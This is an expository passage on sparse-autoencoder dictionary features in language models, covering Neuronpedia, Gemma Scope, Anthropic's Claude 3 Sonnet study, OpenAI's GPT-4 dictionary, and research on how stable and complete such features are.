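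Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, apart from the biases. They expected the direction that detects a feature to roughly match the one that defines it, and sharing the weights saved memory. Shared weights allow false readings like the one citations produce on feature A, and a bias large enough to remove these also weakens the real readings. On MLP layers, they found that separate weights left fewer features inactive.

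They scored 150 dictionary features with OpenAI's method, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and GPT-3.5 to predict the activations. For comparison, they scored 150 units of each of four other types: coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA looks for perpendicular directions with the greatest variation, while ICA looks for directions that vary as independently of one another as possible. Dictionary features had clearly higher average scores in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

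The absolute scores were modest. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, listed without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The fifth is labelled "legal terms and court case references". Features in later layers may also be harder to explain from their inputs alone, since some are easier to understand by the next token they predict. For example, one feature in the last layer predicts closing brackets.

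An earlier test of layer 2 had seemed to show no advantage for dictionary features over the coordinates of the residual stream, because the score combined strongly activating passages with random ones. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage, especially in mostly numeric text. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" lets the simulator predict which passages have high activations, even if it can't predict which tokens within them have the highest.

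A small invented example shows how this can produce a high score.

| Passage | Real activations | Predicted activations |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 8, 10, 9 | 9, 9, 9 |
| Random | 0, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The correlation over all six tokens is 0.98, although the predictions explain none of the variation within either passage. When the researchers scored the two kinds of passage separately, the dictionary features did better than the coordinates on both. The combined score did not show this because a difference between passages had raised the coordinates' score.

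In the published study, Cunningham and colleagues therefore also reported scores for random passages alone. These scores were all much lower, but dictionary features still scored higher than the alternatives, particularly in early layers. They also tested whether the features had an unfair advantage because their negative biases remove weak activations. When they allowed only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions to be active at once, they found that this advantage explained at most a small part of the difference.

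Dictionaries with fewer features than there are dimensions in the residual stream were about as interpretable as larger ones. The higher interpretability scores alone therefore don't show that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, since better-chosen directions could also raise the scores. Larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately.

Comparing a feature with a coordinate of the residual stream shows how the highest activations can differ from the rest. The feature fires mainly on apostrophes, and more weakly on similar punctuation. Ablating it mostly makes "s" less likely as the next token, as in "let's". The residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes also has many of them among its highest activations, but its middle and low activations are mostly on other things.

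The researchers also tested whether changing features could change the model's answer. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should answer "Bob". They ran the model on the same prompt with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied the activations of selected features from that run into the run on the original prompt. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, they needed to change fewer dictionary features than PCA directions to bring the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa prompt, and the total change was smaller with dictionary features. They tested only one task and didn't include MLP neurons in the comparison.

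As in the one-layer model, the dictionary lost some information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly like choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. On MLP layers, many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score, which could leave fewer usable pages than there were neurons.

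## Neuronpedia: from a neuron-explaining game to a library of dictionary features

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, opened Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small. He took the data from OpenAI's neuron project and from Neuroscope, as he recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). Within three weeks he had turned the site into a game, and in early 2024 he rebuilt it around dictionary features.

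### Explaining neurons as a game

The game showed a player one neuron from layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with its top examples as clues. The player could vote for an existing explanation or write a new one, which a language model then scored with OpenAI's method. Lin paid about $0.24 for each score himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, and later to ten. At that price, scoring one explanation for each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons would have cost nearly $9,000.

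Lin listed several ways the project could fail. One was that neurons might be the wrong unit and the site might be unable to adapt to the right one.

Early players soon ran into this problem. One player could find a plausible meaning for most neurons, but said the meanings mostly concerned grammar or pieces of words, and that some neurons combined two patterns with no clear connection. Another wanted a way to enter separate meanings for one neuron. Lin replied that players could join them with "or", though he saw this would become unwieldy for a neuron with four or five meanings. A third pointed out that two neurons can fire on similar words but play completely different roles, which a reader can't discover without knowing what each neuron reads from and writes to the residual stream.

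Neel Nanda liked the site but thought polysemantic neurons were a nearly insurmountable problem for this kind of project. He suggested a button for marking a neuron as a "polysemantic mess". Players could already skip a neuron, but they might do so only because they were bored or stuck. Lin agreed that the site needed a way to record that a neuron had too many meanings.

Hoagy Cunningham, whose team was then training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, told Lin that directions were probably a better unit than neurons. He offered to produce a dictionary for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the layer the game used. By the time Lin released version 1.0, the site had about 3,000 working features from Cunningham and his colleagues Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart. Lin found them less polysemantic than neurons, but about 800 had rather weak activations.

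### Why beating GPT-4 was not enough

Version 1.0 was a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and a shop. In one mode players wrote explanations, and in another they checked other people's and earned currency to spend on hats. Lin reports that users submitted over 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. (A progress update, Lin's *Neuronpedia*, gives a total of about 20,000 explanations, which may include machine-written ones.)

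The players had a low standard to beat, because Bills and colleagues had already found that people explained neurons better than GPT-4 did. A player's explanation that scored 0.25 would beat one from GPT-4 that scored 0.15, but it would still predict the neuron's activations badly.

Players could also see the score they had to beat and try again with different wording. On Neuronpedia's comment pages, one player apologised for submitting many answers for the same neuron while testing which phrasing scored best. Others complained that correct answers scored below GPT-4's wrong ones. Lin considered the scoring one of the game's main flaws. If a neuron's clues were "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation would be "cat" with a colour before it, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher because the scoring tended to ignore context.

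Even a perfect explanation would not have made a polysemantic neuron easier to use. If a player correctly identified three unrelated meanings, a researcher who later saw the neuron fire would still have to work out which one applied. One commenter on the site called a neuron "a polysemantic mess", and another implied that this was to be expected of neurons.

### The change to dictionary features

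Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Lin uploaded about 3,000 of Bloom's features for each of the model's 12 layers and gave them pages modelled on Anthropic's browser. He easily found interesting features, including one for astronomy and one for Star Wars. His explanation of the Star Wars feature scored 96 out of 100.

The collection soon grew to about 295,000 pages and then to more than 600,000, or 16 for every neuron in the model. The later additions included features from attention layers.

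*Announcing Neuronpedia* explains the change mainly as a response to an engineering problem. Sparse autoencoders produce so many features that, even for a small model, researchers struggled to make and store the pages, label the features and organise what they learned. The post predicted that this would get harder as more groups trained dictionaries on larger models, and compared the planned service to biologists' shared genome databases. Lin later added that the game had served only one part of one research question, and that he wanted the site to help more researchers.

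These reasons to host dictionary features aren't evidence that the features are the right units. The announcement described the team as cautiously optimistic and said that if sparse autoencoders proved to be poor tools, the site should help people discover this sooner. A commenter asked how anyone would notice if the features reflected patterns in the text instead of the model's own structure. The reply cited Anthropic's comparison with a randomised model but said the question was still open, partly because a model may need to represent the patterns in its text anyway.

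Players' comments on individual directions were also mixed. One praised a direction that fired on plot summaries rather than on any particular word. Another was surprised that a direction from one of OpenAI's dictionaries seemed polysemantic.

### A feature page, element by element

The Neuronpedia page for one feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has the address gemma-2-2b / 2-gemmascope-res-16k / 1258. The three parts are the model, the dictionary and the feature's number. This dictionary has 16,384 features and describes the residual stream after layer 2.

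GPT-4o mini labelled the feature "phrases related to research findings and reported results in scientific literature". The output tokens suggest something broader. The feature most strongly promotes "reported", followed by other spellings of it, the words "published" and "recorded", and words for "published" or "reported" in French, Spanish and Indonesian. None of these is specific to science. The list is only a rough guide to the model's behaviour, because it leaves out what the later layers do with the feature.

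The feature's density is 1.256%, or about one token in 80. The sample has 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature is active on roughly 59,000 tokens. That is far too many for a reader to check, and the label may describe only the strongest cases. Based on the dictionary's settings, an average of 141 features are active per token, or about 0.9% of the dictionary's features, so this feature is active somewhat more often than average.

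According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, a typical page also has top examples, a list of correlated neurons and a comment section. Users can add their own explanations, vote on existing ones and collect features in lists. They can also type any text into a box to see the feature's activation on each token.

Testing a feature on new text is the best protection against a misleading label. One feature on Neuronpedia, from an OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2 small, has two labels. A user described it as the word "of" after the word "out", while GPT-4 Turbo described it as numerical ratings such as "5 out of 10". Both labels fit "5 out of 10", so more ratings like it wouldn't show which label is better. A reader can instead type "She ran out of the house". If "of" activates the feature strongly, the user's label is better.

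### How a neuron page differs

Like a feature page, the Neuronpedia page for the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small has machine-written labels, a comment section and the same live test. Its two labels don't match. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 wrote that the neuron responds to mentions of a particular NBA player and to repeated numerals or character patterns. Both models used the same labelling method, and neither label has a score.

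Neuronpedia offered live testing in an advanced mode of the game, before it switched units from neurons to dictionary features. Neuroscope's readers had needed a separate program for this. Since the game, Neuronpedia has mainly added output tokens, information about the dictionary, and steering, which lets a user set a unit's activation and compare the model's text with and without the change.

A feature's address, unlike a neuron's, also has to name a dictionary. Everyone who downloads GPT-2 small gets the same neurons, but a feature exists only in the dictionary that someone trained. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* page lists four releases for that model between July 2024 and October 2025, from different groups and with different methods. Feature 1258 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 1258 in another, and even dictionaries for the same layer may divide the concepts differently.

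### Labels that look at the output

Neuronpedia kept using OpenAI's neuron-labelling method for its first dictionary features. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that this method failed for some features because it relies on the tokens on which a feature is active, while those features make more sense in terms of what comes next.

The old method labeled one such feature "citation numbers". In every example, the token after the strongest activation was "8", so the new method labels it "say 8". For another feature, the old label mixed locations, political words and code. The feature's output tokens were all city names, and the new label is "cities".

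With the new method, the labelling model receives the top examples, the tokens right after the strongest activations, and the output tokens, along with an instruction to keep labels short. One feature's label went from a 23-word description to "sounds". Short labels mattered because Neuronpedia had just added attribution graphs, which have little space for text. These diagrams show the features that contribute to a model's next token. Lin acknowledges that the method may miss subtle patterns in long passages, though he had not found an example.

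The "say 8" label is uncertain because the feature's own output tokens were unrelated to the number 8. The feature might promote "8" through later layers, or it might only be active where an 8 tends to follow. Steering could help distinguish these possibilities, because raising the feature's activation should make the model write "8" more often if the label is right.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

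Most dictionaries on the early site described GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with pages on Neuronpedia. The autoencoders cover every layer of both models and have over 30 million features in total, though *Gemma Scope* (2024) notes that many of these probably overlap. The project used about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B.

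Google DeepMind chose features over neurons because neurons are often polysemantic. One example feature in the announcement responds to idioms. It activates on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on "socks" in "knock their socks off", though the two words have little in common.

Gemma Scope also changed the autoencoder's activation function from a ReLU to a JumpReLU, which sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. In the two-neuron layer, subtracting 0.75 and applying a ReLU removed the false citation reading from a Korean text, but also cut the reading for a real citation from 1 to 0.25. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.75 also removes the false reading, but leaves the real one at 1. The autoencoder can therefore detect whether a concept is present without distorting its strength.

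Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, covering all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, with up to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders, which reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, and dictionaries that span several layers. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it and trained over a trillion parameters in total. A month later, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported that users could browse more than 64 million features from the release, though some models still lacked pages or labels.

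One of these features has the label "the concept of drift" on Neuronpedia. It promotes "drifted" and "drifts" but also "driftwood", which suggests that it may respond partly to the word itself. The other tokens it promotes include unrelated fragments such as "carbur" and "BusABC". At a density of 0.004%, the feature would be active on fewer than 200 tokens in the sample behind the Gemma 2 page, compared with almost 5,000 of the about 122 million tokens Neuronpedia used for the newer page.

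*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the Gemma Scope team had by then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still hoped other researchers would find the tools useful.

### Open source, and the end of Goodfire's interface

In March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of its data. At the time the site covered 11 models and had over 50 million explanations, so machines had written nearly all of them. The release lets a research group run its own copy with private models and dictionaries, and would let others keep the pages available if the main site closed.

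Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched its own interface in September 2024. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a chat window for Meta's Llama 3 8B in which users could see which features had most influenced a response and then change them. Goodfire designed the interface for people who wanted to try the method, and it removed many features it considered harmful.

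To steer the model, the interface rebuilt the layer's activations with one feature changed and added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature's contribution changed. If the feature's activation went from 2 to 5, the layer's activations changed by three times the feature's direction. To block a feature, the interface also allowed negative values, which the autoencoder never produces.

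Goodfire found that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suspected that a concept can be spread over several layers, so a change in one layer affects only part of it. Many features also had near-duplicates that responded to similar inputs. Strengthening one of these features usually worked, but suppressing a behaviour often required blocking several of them. Users therefore couldn't tell from a feature's examples alone whether steering it would work.

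In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice that it had retired the interface and the API that let other programs use it. It gave no reason. The retirement is weak evidence about the quality of Goodfire's dictionaries, because Neuronpedia still listed another of them, for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, in October 2026. Neuronpedia had announced pages for that dictionary in November 2025, in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*.

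### Neurons return to the site

Neuronpedia kept its original neuron pages, and in April 2026 it added new ones for an unusual transformer. OpenAI had trained this model on Python code in a way that set most of its weights to zero, which makes the connections between neurons easier to follow. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe the new pages in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Negative activations also carry meaning in this model, so each page shows the strongest positive and negative examples side by side, with a separate label for each. One neuron has its highest activations on the keyword "for" and its lowest on the function name "sorted". A page with only the highest activations would not have shown "sorted". Lin and colleagues warned that nobody had fully validated the work yet.

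By November 2026 the site had far more neurons. Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the first page of its documentation, lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, with explanations from "community researchers". GPT-2 small's neurons make up less than half a percent of these, so nearly all of them must have been added later. The page also lists dictionary features, 36,000 attention heads and a tool that translates activations into English.

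It is unclear exactly when or why Neuronpedia added them. The documentation gives no date or reason, and none of the post titles on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, up to 15 October 2026 mentions them. Renewed research interest may have contributed, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had reported that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as dictionary features do.

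## Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: dictionary features in large models

Anthropic's 2023 comparison of features with neurons used a one-layer model with 512 neurons, which left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on the much larger models people use. In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time.

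The researchers trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training took less compute. They also suspected that large models spread some concepts over several layers. The stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a dictionary trained on it can combine the parts of such a concept, while a dictionary trained on one MLP layer would capture only one part.

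| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The test for dead features used a sample of 10 million tokens. The third dictionary had eight times as many features as the second, but only about four times as many usable ones.

Anthropic published a browser with the study. Its pages show top examples and, as in 2023, random examples from equal intervals across the activation range. The texts come from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They don't include the user-assistant conversations that Anthropic used to fine-tune the model, so a page may not show what a feature does in a chat. The browser also has a map that places features with similar directions close together. Features for Alcatraz and the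 Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks, are near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, readers outside Anthropic couldn't run their own texts through the model's features.

### The comparison with neurons

Templeton and colleagues first checked whether the features were copies of neurons. A feature in the residual stream could be tracking one neuron from an earlier MLP layer, in which case a neuron browser would have shown the same thing without an autoencoder.

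For a random sample of features from the 1M dictionary, the researchers correlated each feature's activations with those of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers inspected the best matches for some of the features and found almost no resemblance in meaning. The features didn't match single coordinates of the residual stream either.

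A correlation of 0.3 means the neuron accounts for 9% of the variance in the feature's activation. If a feature were the sum of 11 independent neurons that varied equally, each neuron would have a correlation of 1/√11 with it, or about 0.3. The result therefore shows that most features don't correspond to a single neuron, but some might still be combinations of a fairly small number of neurons.

The researchers also checked whether the neurons had clear meanings of their own. They read examples for 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They then repeated the automated explanation test from 2023 on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, this time with Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family. The features scored significantly higher on average.

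Another test measured specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well the activating text matched the explanation, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the explanation cleanly identifies the text). Randomly chosen features again scored significantly higher than randomly chosen neurons, which in this test came from the layer just before the dictionary.

On these tests, features still had an advantage over neurons in a production model. But part of that advantage may come from the part of the model the features describe. In the one-layer study, features and neurons described the same 512 activations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features describe the residual stream, which combines the outputs of attention layers and many MLP layers, while the neurons are hidden units inside single MLP layers. The residual stream might contain more recognisable concepts than any single MLP layer. Comparing one MLP layer's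 hidden units with a dictionary trained on them would have separated the effect of the dictionary from the effect of location, but the study didn't include that comparison.

The correlation test also covered only the 1M dictionary. Many of the study's best-known features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, come from the 34M dictionary.

### Testing the code-error feature

Feature 1M/1013764 shows how a reader could get from a page of examples to a well-tested label. Its examples include array overflows, divisions by zero, attempts to add a string to a number, and programs that exit with an error code. The obvious label is "errors in code", but a narrower one, such as errors in one programming language, or a broader one, such as mistakes in any kind of text, might also fit.

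The researchers tested the feature on short texts they wrote. In a Python function for adding two numbers, they misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", and the feature fired on the misspelled name. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two languages that look quite different from Python. These tests changed only the language, whereas top examples differ from one another in many ways and so are poor evidence about which property the feature responds to.

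Next the researchers put "rihgt" into walking directions in English. The feature stayed inactive, so it isn't a general detector of typos. A list of top examples could not have shown this, because it contains only texts on which the feature fires. The feature also fired when a program divided 1 by 0 or called a function to repeat a word −1 times. Neither program contained a misspelling, so "typos in code" would have been too narrow a description of the feature.

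These tests all concern what activates the feature. To find out whether it also affects what the model writes, the researchers steered the model by holding the feature at a fixed value on every token. They kept the part of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct, as Goodfire's interface does.

When the researchers set the feature to three times its highest observed activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. The model ordinarily predicted an error message for the program containing "rihgt", but with the feature set to −5 times that maximum, it predicted 3, the output the program would have printed without the bug. When the researchers also added the prompt symbol for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling, though this result depended on the exact form of the prompt.

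The steering results show that the direction can push the model towards treating code as broken or as correct. They are weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because both settings are outside the range that the feature reaches by itself. The researchers usually needed such extreme values, possibly because related features normally fire together and they were changing only one. At about 100 times the feature's maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one repeated token. Anthropic later described the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet as qualitative in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024).

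A comparison with a simpler way of finding directions suggests that the dictionary had found something useful. For each of seven concepts, the researchers averaged the activations on one or two examples with the concept and subtracted the average on one or two examples without it. For two concepts, steering with the resulting direction worked as well as steering with the dictionary feature. For the other five, including code errors, only the dictionary feature worked. Directions calculated from more examples might have done better.

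The feature labeled "errors in code" may not cover every error. The researchers suspect that many other features represent different kinds of errors.

### Strongly active features may matter little

Templeton and colleagues found that the pages of the features most active on a prompt can be a poor guide to understanding the model's answer. They gave the model the text "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it should complete with "Sacramento". They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany".

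The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and the California feature was the 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Across this prompt and one about emotions, the correlation between a feature's activation and its effect was 0.12. A gradient-based estimate, which is much faster than ablating every feature, had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects.

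The researchers call the Kobe Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts, the influential features described only the input or the output, not any steps in between.

Readers can also infer too much from a label about why a feature is active. When the researchers asked the model about itself, the active features included ones for ghosts, robots and AI that threatens humanity. They warn that this doesn't imply that the model has malicious goals. The model might, for example, use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that it is harmless.

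### Weak activations and missed cases

The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353, are nearly all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers chose four features whose meanings seemed simple and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each fitted the feature's label. The strong activations fitted very well, and the fit got worse as the activations got weaker. For instance, a feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

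The researchers had several possible explanations for why features were less specific when weakly active. The model might use activation strength to represent confidence, or a feature might respond weakly to related ideas. The dictionary might also separate concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. They were not very concerned, because strong activations affect the model most, and they had found that setting weak activations to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

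Sensitivity was harder to measure. Measuring it requires a fair sample of texts about the concept, and any way of generating those texts can favour some kinds over others. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, so that it is correctly inactive on many texts that fit the label. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is impressive, but these sentences are an easy case, and the test doesn't show how often the feature fails to activate on a passing mention of the bridge.

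The same feature also fires on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Setting the feature to ten times its maximum activation made the model begin to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration based on this feature, was online for 24 hours.

Even a concept as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge involves several feature pages. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in many languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks.

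### What the dictionaries left out

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream. Up to 35% of the variance was therefore missing from the browser. The researchers left this missing part unchanged in the steering experiments, so those experiments don't show what it does.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. They looked at the five most active features for each concept and judged whether any of the machine-written explanations referred specifically to that concept.

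Rare concepts were the most likely to lack a feature. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers compared how often a name appeared in the training data with whether it had a feature. In each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, which had 12 million live features, this threshold is slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

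The reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a reader would find no page for New York City and would have to combine the two features, like a Neuroscope reader who needed to combine several neurons.

The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With their methods, finding all of them in every layer would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude 3 Sonnet.

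### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In June 2024, OpenAI announced a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*. OpenAI had earlier built Microscope and the GPT-2 neuron viewer. Six of the nine researchers on the new paper had worked on the 2023 project to explain GPT-2's neurons.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the autoencoder on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens in passages of 64 tokens. The autoencoder uses a rule called TopK instead of a sparsity penalty. TopK keeps the *k* highest feature values for each token and sets the others to zero. If *k* is 2, feature values of 5, 4, 0.3 and 0.2 become 5, 4, 0 and 0. A sparsity penalty would also lower the first two values, because lower values reduce the loss. TopK leaves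 them unchanged, but it uses the same number of features for every token, however many concepts are present.

Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary by the same test. The team had found two changes that helped. They started training with each feature's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its decoder weights, and they added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones had missed.

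OpenAI's dictionary recovered 98.2% of the prediction loss on the measure that Anthropic had used for its one-layer model. Gao and colleagues thought this figure overstated the dictionary's quality, as Anthropic's team had thought of its own figure. They instead estimated the computing power needed to train a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place, which was about 10% of what GPT-4's training had used. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

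The researchers tested how much of a reconstruction they could explain by replacing the activations of GPT-2 small's features with values predicted from explanations. These explanations were short token patterns that a program had extracted from examples. In the best case, the model did better than a table that predicts each token from the previous one. The replacement still lost most of what the dictionary had preserved, although these patterns are too simple to describe many features.

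The study compared GPT-4's features with single coordinates of the residual stream rather than with MLP neurons, which would have been a stronger baseline. On 61 classification tasks, such as recognising French or base64, the best single feature did better on average than the best coordinate. In GPT-2 small, features also had narrower effects. Ablating a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of possible output tokens, compared with 60% for a coordinate.

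OpenAI's new viewer displays features of GPT-4 and GPT-2 small with passages that activate them. The passages come from the Pile, not from OpenAI's own training data. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice on the site that only 65,536 features were available. If this refers to the GPT-4 dictionary, it is about 0.4% of the total.

One feature in OpenAI's announcement is labeled "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". Four of the five passages shown for it fit the label, including one about software with "warts". The fifth describes the images in a person's brain as perfect, so the feature may respond to perfection as well as flaws.

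Willison used the site's random-feature button and found feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. All three might involve dealing with an authority, or the feature might be polysemantic.

Gao and colleagues show how features they chose as good examples differ from features they picked at random. One chosen feature responds to ratification in several languages, in both its top examples and its random ones. One randomly picked feature has top examples about academies, but its random examples include a mathematics journal and a museum called the Hall of Flame.

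Most features for GPT-2 small seemed interpretable to OpenAI's researchers, even on random activations. For GPT-4, a large fraction of the random activations were not yet adequately monosemantic. The researchers hoped that better methods and larger dictionaries would solve this, but acknowledged that they had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

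## Tests of whether dictionary features are stable, complete and useful

Readers of a feature's page usually assume that the feature is part of the model and not an artifact of the dictionary's training. They also assume that the label covers what the feature does and that the feature matters to the model's output. Anthropic had tested these assumptions in detail on a handful of features, such as those for Arabic script and code errors. From 2024, other researchers tested them more widely, with less encouraging results.

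### How many features a concept gets

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features often replace a broad one, an effect called feature splitting. In Anthropic's one-layer model, a small dictionary had a single base64 feature, while a larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and stretches that decode into readable text. A reader could therefore find one concept or three, depending on the dictionary, even if the pages of both were accurate.

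Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features in a Gemma Scope dictionary, one that responds to tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and one to tokens beginning with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to recognise, and whether one feature or two is better depends on the task. But splitting may also remove the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into commas, full stops and question marks. If the model itself uses punctuation as a category, the larger dictionary then lacks a feature for it.

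Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would arrive at a single correct set of features, with nothing missing and nothing that breaks down into simpler parts. They copied features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features into one of 768, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If the reconstruction error fell, the new feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had a similar feature, and the two together counted the same information twice.

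Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, and features like these tended to reduce the error. One responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing some concepts altogether, as Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many London boroughs.

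The sparsity penalty causes a different problem in larger dictionaries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. A dictionary with six features describes a blue square with "blue" at 1 and "square" at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine features can have one feature for each colour-shape combination. Since each feature's direction has a length of 1, the blue-square feature needs an activation of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the nine combinations even though the network represents only six concepts.

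To test whether dictionary features can be broken into more basic ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein was a mixture of scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". The rugby feature's parts included sports, Ireland and words starting with "R". When GPT-4o mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

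The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein feature may lie outside these parts. A network could also represent Einstein similarly to other scientists while still representing him as a separate concept. The conclusion about dictionary size is stronger. Across the dictionaries they tested, Leask and colleagues found no size at which the features stopped changing. They are unsure whether a single correct set of features exists, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as Anthropic's.

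### Training the same dictionary twice

Even at a fixed size, the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each of the 32,768 features in one dictionary with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, once for the encoder weights and once for the directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

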